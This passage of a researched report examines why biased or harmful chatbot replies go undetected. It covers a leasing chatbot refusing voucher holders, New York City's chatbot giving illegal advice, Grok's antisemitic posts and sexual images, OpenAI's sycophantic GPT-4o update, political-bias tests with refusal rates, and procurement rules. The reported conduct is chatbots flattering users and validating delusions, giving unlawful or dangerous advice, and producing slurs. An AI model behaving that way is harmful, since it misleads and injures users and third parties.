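However, Open Communities described a preprogrammed system and accused the companies of using it on purpose, so the bias did not come from a model's training data. A human clerk with the same orders could also have turned Richardson away. But the chatbot applied the rule to every enquiry, at any hour, and may also have made the rule easier to prove, because investigators could ask it the same question at one property after another.

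Richardson could complain because the chatbot gave the real reason for refusing her, in an explicit sentence about vouchers. Wachter and colleagues worried that automated systems deprive people of the signals that make them suspect discrimination, but Richardson received one. If the chatbot had replied that no flats were available, she would probably have looked elsewhere, and Open Communities would have had no complaint to start from. But she saw only her own refusal. It took an investigation of more than six months to establish that the refusals followed a pattern, and census-style figures to show whom it hurt.

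### Wrong answers from a city's chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow its rules, promising them "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. About five months later, The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested it. The chatbot replied that landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, although the law forbids this except in rare circumstances. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), the chatbot also replied that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city.

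Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot on the city's website, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added a warning not to treat replies as legal advice, improved some replies and apparently limited the questions the chatbot would answer. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced the chatbot's removal in January 2026, and it was gone by 4 February, about 22 months after the first report. In its notice, the city said only that the "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

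Mamdani cut the chatbot to help close a $12 billion budget gap, not because of bias, and called the chatbot "functionally unusable". He put its cost at about half a million dollars, or 0.004% of the gap, so the saving was mostly symbolic. Press reports contributed to the decision, because a member of his transition team had seen them and suggested the cut. The chatbot was removed only after voters had replaced the mayor who defended it.

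The wrong answers could hurt voucher holders, who were not the chatbot's intended users. A landlord who would rather not accept vouchers has no reason to report a convenient answer, and a tenant whom that landlord turns away never sees the chatbot. In the hiring experiment, biased recommendations likewise satisfied the employer, and the rejected applicant did not know about them. The Markup tested what the chatbot would write, and its account of the removal names no tenant who lost a home because of the answers, so the harm here is an unmeasured risk.

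### How long each fault stayed hidden

| System | Time before the fault became public | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Less than a day after launch | Microsoft shut it down at once |
| Grok, May 2025 | Hours after the change | xAI reversed the change |
| Grok, July 2025 | Hours after the update | The update was live for 16 hours in all |
| Lee Luda | Less than three weeks after launch | Scatter Lab suspended it on day 19 |
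| Gemini's images of people | About three weeks after launch | Google paused them the same week |
| New York City's chatbot | About five months after launch | The city removed it about 22 months later |
| Harbor Group's leasing chatbot | Unknown | A settlement came about a year after the investigation began |

The two voucher cases are at the bottom of the table, and the time for Harbor Group could be longer than listed, because the published accounts give the date of the investigation, not of the first refusal. Whether the replies are public probably matters too. Tay and Grok posted in public, so anybody could read and copy an offensive reply. Luda replied in private chats, so its users had to share screenshots first, and its fault took longer to become public than Tay's.

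A simple calculation shows how widely such delays can differ. If reports arrive at random, the average wait for the first one is:

average wait in days = 1 ÷ (biased replies per day × share that somebody reports publicly)

Suppose three chatbots each give 100 biased replies a day. The first writes slurs, and somebody posts one in 50 of these, so the average wait before one becomes public is 1 ÷ (100 × 0.02), or half a day. The second openly refuses voucher holders, and one refusal in 5,000 leads to a public complaint, so the average wait is 50 days. The third gives women vaguer advice about pay. If one such reply in a million led to a public report, the average wait would be 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

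These shares are invented, but their order is realistic. People can recognise a slur without comparing replies or knowing the law. Recognising the problem with a refusal over a voucher takes someone who knows the law or knows whom to ask. The nurse who got vague pay advice would need to see thousands of other people's replies to notice the bias. An auditor can find bias sooner by testing for it, as The Markup did, and a developer could do so before launch.

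### Systems that came back and systems that did not

Microsoft kept Tay offline, and New York removed its chatbot. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda and later relaunched it. Google, xAI and PERQ each repaired or switched off one part of their product and kept the rest running.

Whether the developer could isolate the fault may explain these outcomes. Google could turn off Gemini's images of people without changing its text replies, xAI could delete an instruction, and PERQ could rewrite its answer about vouchers. Tay had learned its prejudices from users, and Luda had learned to write from an enormous collection of private conversations, so neither had a single faulty sentence that its developer could remove. The offensiveness of the replies doesn't explain the outcomes, since Grok's praise of Hitler was as extreme as anything that led a company to withdraw a chatbot for good.

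New York's chatbot does not fit this explanation. It gave wrong answers on many subjects, which made it hard to repair, but it stayed online for almost two years after the report. The city had announced it as part of a large overhaul of its digital services, and Adams had publicly defended it, promising "the best chatbot system on the globe". Removing it would have meant admitting a failure, which his successor could do without political harm. Isolating a fault makes it easier to keep a system running, but whoever controls the system must also want to act. Other explanations would also fit so few cases, such as companies having more money at stake in 2025 than in 2016.

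The Grok incident has the fullest record of how institutions responded. On 14 July 2025, six days after the worst posts, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts of up to $200 million each with xAI and three competitors (CDAO, 2025). The department must have been preparing these contracts before the scandal, so the date shows only that it did not cancel xAI's award.

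The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, was close to a deal with xAI but backed out after Grok's antisemitic posts, according to emails that Wired obtained and that The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk’s xAI a huge contract* summarises. In August, the GSA approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for federal use, but not Grok. Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved* reports that later that month a senior GSA official wrote to staff that the White House had ordered Grok back on the list.

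GSA staff then tested two versions of Grok for systematic bias and tried to reproduce the July posts. The agency decided that Grok 4 met its guidelines. On 25 September it announced that federal agencies could buy Grok 4 for 42 cents until March 2027, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). More than 30 advocacy groups objected that using Grok went against the administration's policy on ideological bias in AI.

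Of these cases, this one has the most direct evidence that a buyer held back because of biased replies. However, Grok reached the GSA's list less than two months after its competitors, and a quarrel between Musk and President Trump that summer may also have contributed to the delay. The GSA was reacting to posts that had been in the news around the world, so the episode supports the claim that widely publicized bias can slow deployment, but it is not evidence about the effects of undetected bias.

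Public figures on Grok's users begin too late to show how many it lost in July 2025. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, reported about 89 million monthly users of Grok's AI features at the end of 2025 and about 117 million on 31 March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). This 31% rise in three months makes a lasting collapse seem unlikely. However, the figures include any registered user who interacted with the service at least once in 30 days, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), a document for investors. Grok is also built into X, which has about 550 million users according to Social Media Today (2026), so many people may use Grok because it is there and not because they chose it over a competitor.

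Payment is a stricter test of willingness to use a product. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that SpaceX had 800,000 paying weekly users for Grok Bot by November 2026. Musk named the cost of serving them as the problem, calling it "unsustainably high" compared with revenue. Without a count from before the scandals, this figure too shows only that many people will pay for a product with Grok's name on it.

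### Injuries other than bias

Grok's largest scandal of 2026 was about sexual images, not bias. Users had it produce more than three million of them by one estimate, including over 23,000 of children. Several US states and allied governments opened investigations, according to a letter to the defence secretary from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The scandal happened in January, during a three-month period in which Grok's monthly users rose by 31%. Some of the growth may have come from people who wanted such images. The harm fell on the people depicted, many of whom had presumably never used Grok and so could not reduce its use by leaving.

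Warren wrote because the Defense Department had reportedly agreed to allow Grok in its classified systems, despite other agencies' warnings about Grok's security. SpaceX later warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode, which it evidently still offered, could damage its reputation and bring regulatory trouble, according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler is SpaceX's problem now*.

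Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over unsafe replies of another kind, following a suit by Florida in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The October claims are too recent for a court to have decided them. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July, a month after Florida sued, but that total predates the other eight suits and can't show whether some worried parents stopped their children from using ChatGPT.

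### Faults that never become incidents

Somebody has to detect a biased reply before it can cause a scandal, so the public record greatly underrepresents the implicit bias that Zhou and colleagues worried about. The earlier calculation of waiting times shows by how much. If reports arrive at random, the chance that a fault has come to light after a given time is:

share discovered = 1 − e^(−time ÷ average wait)

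Suppose there are 100 chatbots of each of the three kinds. After a year, somebody would have exposed practically all of those that write slurs or openly refuse voucher holders, but only about four of those that give women vaguer pay advice, because 1 − e^(−365 ÷ 10,000) is about 0.036. A reader of the news would conclude that unequal advice was rare, although in this example it is as common as the other two problems.

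The same selection makes companies look quicker to stop biased replies than they are. Most known cases ended within weeks because the faults that come to light are mainly easy to see. A chatbot whose bias nobody has found for five years is missing from the table, so its long delay isn't counted.

Incidents also lack a comparison group. Measuring how many users Grok lost because of the July posts would require a similar chatbot, equally prominent on a social network, that had no scandal in the same months. The best substitute would be xAI's daily counts of users and cancellations before and after 8 July, preferably split by group, since Jewish users had more reason to leave than others. Even those counts would measure only the effect of a bias that had been reported worldwide.

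## What developers' documents show about how they weigh the costs

Google, xAI and Scatter Lab acted within days after the public saw what their chatbots produced. Companies decide before release how hard to look for less visible bias. They publish a good deal about that decision, but they also use these documents to advertise their products, so it helps to compare what they write with what they did.

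### Research chatbots before ChatGPT

In 2020 Google described a chatbot called Meena but did not let the public try it, citing safety as a reason. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, point out that this caution also made it hard for other researchers to reproduce the experiments.

Dinan and colleagues, several of whom worked at Facebook, named three ways a chatbot can do harm. It may produce offensive content itself, as Tay did. It may agree with a user's prejudice. It may also give dangerous advice as if it were an expert, for example about mixing alcohol with a painkiller. They proposed that researchers work through eight topics before releasing a model: its intended use, its audience, the good and harm it might do, tests for both, the views of outside experts and communities, policies against misuse, what to disclose, and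 how to use complaints from users to improve the model. They did not want this framework to block beneficial research "except in extreme circumstances".

The paper does not cover differences in how well a chatbot serves demographic groups. A team could therefore run all the safety tests the paper supplies and never learn whether its chatbot gives women vaguer advice about pay.

Dinan and colleagues' paper is most useful on conflicts between values. Money that a team spends on one value can't be spent on another, and the people harmed by a choice are often not the ones who benefit from it. The paper imagines a companion chatbot that comforts millions of people and harms a handful, and notes that ethical theories disagree about whether to release it. It also imagines a chatbot that always tells people what they most want to hear, and asks whether governments should regulate it like a drug.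 OpenAI faced a mild version of the second problem four years later.

In a 2022 paper on LaMDA, the successor to Meena, Google's researchers wrote that they had trained the model to give fewer replies biased against particular groups, but that such biases are hard to detect because they take many subtle forms. Zhou and colleagues expressed the same worry later that year. Google, too, at first withheld LaMDA from the general public.

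Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022, and journalists soon got it to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories. Meta argued that public trials were necessary for progress and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's messages as inappropriate.

That rate measures only what users noticed, disliked and reported. Only about a quarter of participants gave any feedback. Someone who agreed with a stereotype had no reason to flag it, and users usually don't notice when they get worse service. The rate could therefore measure complaints accurately and still be weak evidence about implicit bias.

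### Who bears which cost

| Decision | Cost | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving bias in | Harm from biased replies | Users, and people who never chose the chatbot |
| | Lawsuits and investigations | Developer |
| | Lost contracts | Developer |
| | Damaged reputation | Developer |
| Removing bias | Refusals of harmless requests | Users |
| | Blander answers | Users, and the developer if they leave |
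| | Slower release | Developer, and users who have to wait |
| | Spending on tests | Developer |

Unlike the harm to users, the developer's own losses mostly depend on discovery:

expected loss to the developer = chance of discovery × loss if discovered

The chatbot that gives women vaguer pay advice 100 times a day had a 3.6% chance of exposure within a year. If exposure would cost the company $10 million, its expected loss is $360,000, so paying $500,000 for a test that finds and fixes the fault would be a bad investment. But about 36,500 women would get the worse advice that year, and if one in 100 of them ended up with $1,000 less in pay, they would lose $365,000 in total. Counting both losses, the total is $725,000, and the test is worth its price. The amounts are invented, but whenever a fault is hard to discover, what is good for the company differs from what is good for everyone.

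Testing is expensive mainly because it needs human judges. Participants in a 2021 workshop described human judgement as the most reliable way to evaluate a chatbot, but slow and costly (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog*). Each extra quality the judges rate, such as bias or coherence, makes the task harder and more expensive, so researchers tend to drop some. The earlier calculation for pay advice required about 29,400 conversations to detect a gap of one percentage point. If a person took two minutes to grade each one, the grading would take 980 hours, or about six months of full-time work, for one question about one pair of groups.

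Models that grade other models have made such tests far cheaper since then, but reading real conversations after release is still a bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones. Such a group would presumably give subtle bias a low priority.

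### When companies pay for fairness work

Interviews with people who build AI systems suggest that companies often respond to the same incentives. In a 2019 study, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at ten large technology companies and found that teams often learned of serious fairness problems only after launch, from customers' complaints or the press. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for a 2021 study. They also found that most companies reacted to outside pressure such as bad publicity, and that staff who worked on fairness got little credit for it in their performance reviews.

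In a 2022 study, Michael Madaio and colleagues asked 33 practitioners how their teams chose which groups to cover in their tests. The teams considered how severe the harm could be, but also how easily they could collect data, the likely damage to the brand and the needs of important customers or markets. A small group that speaks an uncommon language would rank low on the last three even if biased replies hurt its members most.

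In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues reported interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics. These employees struggled to get attention because their companies organised work around product launches and rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that had given these employees influence.

These studies cover AI products in general, and the interviews predate most of the competition that ChatGPT set off. People who agree to talk about fairness may also be unusually frustrated with their employers. But the studies all found that companies spend money on fixing visible, measurable faults, as the calculation above would predict.

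### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. This is an unusually well-documented case of a developer weighing a harmful fault against evidence that users liked the product, although the fault was not social bias.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an updated model did well on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and behaviour with other users'. Both results favoured release, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company launched the update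 because users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version of ChatGPT won its A/B test because people came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too sycophantic, but managers approved it for the sake of engagement. OpenAI had written that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team objected outside that testing, but the Times report suggests that managers had a much clearer warning than OpenAI's account does.

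An earlier sign came in March, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had, according to the Times investigation reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

OpenAI thinks that several changes combined to cause the fault. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores each reply on several measures and trains the model to produce replies with a high weighted total. Suppose that there are only two measures, with these invented scores:

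| Reply | Quality | User approval | Total at weights of 80% and 20% | Total at weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Between an honest reply and a flattering one, training favours the honest reply when approval has little weight and the flattering one when the weights are equal, even though the replies haven't changed. The same shift would happen with a stereotype that users enjoyed hearing.

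OpenAI watched the update for two days, changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before release, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. Its examples of such problems were hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, but not social bias.

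OpenAI did carry out the withdrawal, but most of the rest consists of promises that outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI later went against vocal users when it announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that fans, who had saved the model once before, protested partly because its successor seemed cold. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. Blander answers therefore do annoy people, but such a small group can complain loudly without much effect on total use.

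On 12 June 2026, more than a year after the update, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena for records on sycophancy, child safety and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Experiments had by then found that flattery can make a chatbot more attractive, so a developer that waits for users to leave before it acts may face an investigation first.

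### Tests of political bias

Political slant has received more public testing from developers than most kinds of social bias. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published in October of that year, the company describes how it wrote the roughly 500 questions for its test. Each of 100 topics has five versions, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades each reply for five faults:

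- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, so the 30% reduction that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 would put its scores between 0.07 and 0.10. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and the most on charged liberal ones.

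OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all replies showed signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, however. If the share of political conversations were the same as the 5.75% that Anthropic found for Claude in the United States, the rate among political replies could be as high as:

0.0001 ÷ 0.0575 ≈ 0.0017, or about one in 575

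This is still low, and hard to reconcile with the Stanford study, in which Americans perceived a left-leaning slant on most questions, most of all in OpenAI's models. The questions differed, however, and the Americans judged slant by their own standards, whereas OpenAI's grader checked for breaches of OpenAI's rules, so a company can meet its own definition of objectivity and still seem biased to the public.

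Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics for its November 2025 test. Apart from even-handedness, it measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Anthropic gives all three figures in its text for four of the six models:

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near zero | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% | 46% |
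| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% | 35% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 9% | 31% |

Developers do not seem to need refusals to achieve fairness, since Llama 4 was the least even-handed model here and refused most often, while Grok 4 almost never refused. OpenAI's results support this, because the GPT-5 models improved on all five faults, including unjustified refusals. More users also trusted the results of the neutral instructions that Stanford Graduate School of Business described. The conflict between relevance and bias that Zhou and colleagues saw in 2022 may therefore have been a weakness of early models.

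Conflicts still arise, especially when a developer applies one remedy to every request. For example, Google's attempt to vary the people in Gemini's pictures made historical scenes inaccurate. The political tests can't show whether reducing stereotypes makes a chatbot less useful, because they measured neither stereotypes nor general usefulness.

Anthropic's comparison has weaknesses that favour its own models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies, although GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude's in 92% of cases, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic also ran Claude with its usual hidden instructions, which tell it to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so ChatGPT users may get more balanced replies than GPT-5's score of 89% suggests. Businesses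 that build on Claude may also configure it to express their own views.

OpenAI and Anthropic justify this work differently. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is useful for learning only if people trust it to be objective. Henderson and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017, and neither gives figures on users who left. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, but it also argues that a model that is more persuasive for one side fails to respect users' independence, a reason that would apply even if nobody noticed the slant.

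Fortune (2025) pointed to another possible motive, noting that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The campaign may help explain why Anthropic released a ranking of competitors when it did. But it can't explain why Anthropic began working on neutrality, because the company had trained Claude on traits such as avoiding partisan stances since early 2024 and had published assessments of political bias with its models since February 2025.

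Anthropic writes in its 2026 *Election safeguards update* that it runs its political bias tests before every launch. It reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, nearly the same as a year earlier. Neither company's 2025 report set a pass mark for release. The scores show that the companies measure political bias, but not that a bad result would delay a product.

### Federal purchasing rules

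The US government has tried to make neutrality a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025 against "woke AI" sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued that December, explains how to apply the principles.

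The December rules require less measurement than the order's title might suggest. Every seller must supply an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, only if they decide they need more information. The rules exempt national security systems and expire after two years unless the office extends them. The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the rules ban no particular model, but an agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a breach.

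Some agencies went further. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May, requires contractors to test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and to correct serious bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment. Because the clause includes demographic bias, it covers some of the social bias that worried Zhou and colleagues, as well as political slant.

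GSA staff tested Grok for bias in 2025, and the agency revised its AI procurement clause twice in 2026. The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems must not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the June draft was stricter about the contractor's duty. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the final version, which dropped most of the language about unbiased AI.

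| Version | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the two principles |
| June draft | Ensure that it does |
| Final clause | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |

Industry had objected that nobody could keep the June promise. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, wrote that contractors who merely operate somebody else's model can't guarantee its neutrality, and warned of a "chilling effect" on AI adoption (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. If these objections were right, a rule against biased replies could slow the government's use of chatbots more than the replies themselves had. The companies objecting also had an interest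 in lighter duties.

Supporters of the principles argue that neutral systems maintain public trust in government. Critics mostly doubt that officials can define neutrality without abusing the definition. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should test models for bias but worries that "ideological content" could mean whatever an official dislikes (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves some room for political pressure, but less than the drafts did.

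GSA's final clause, scheduled to take effect on 19 October 2026, covers chatbots and other tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA may run its own tests for bias and suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor must pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order. That charge would do little to deter xAI, which sells its chatbot to agencies for 42 cents, so the risk of losing later business probably matters more.

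Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in a model's output. Of these duties, this one is the most relevant to undetected bias because it could reveal a fault that no user has noticed, though only if the contractor has measured the increase.

The rules also matter to people outside government. Lawfare notes that agencies increasingly use language models to deliver benefits and services, so a biased reply could affect someone who never chose to use the system.

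### Europe and the US states

European law puts more weight on discrimination than on political neutrality. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to check their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because someone asks it for career advice. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

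Some American states have passed comparable laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on applicants or workers, even if the effect is unintended. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect against discrimination, but it later postponed the law's start.

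In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It criticised Colorado's law by name, on the grounds that the law might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on different groups. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* predicted that states would challenge the order in court. Developers may therefore fear that one government will treat as ideology the protections against discrimination that another requires.

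The conflict is smaller for testing than for the choice of remedy. A paired-prompt audit that varies users' names would produce useful evidence under both the Illinois law and the Energy Department's clause.
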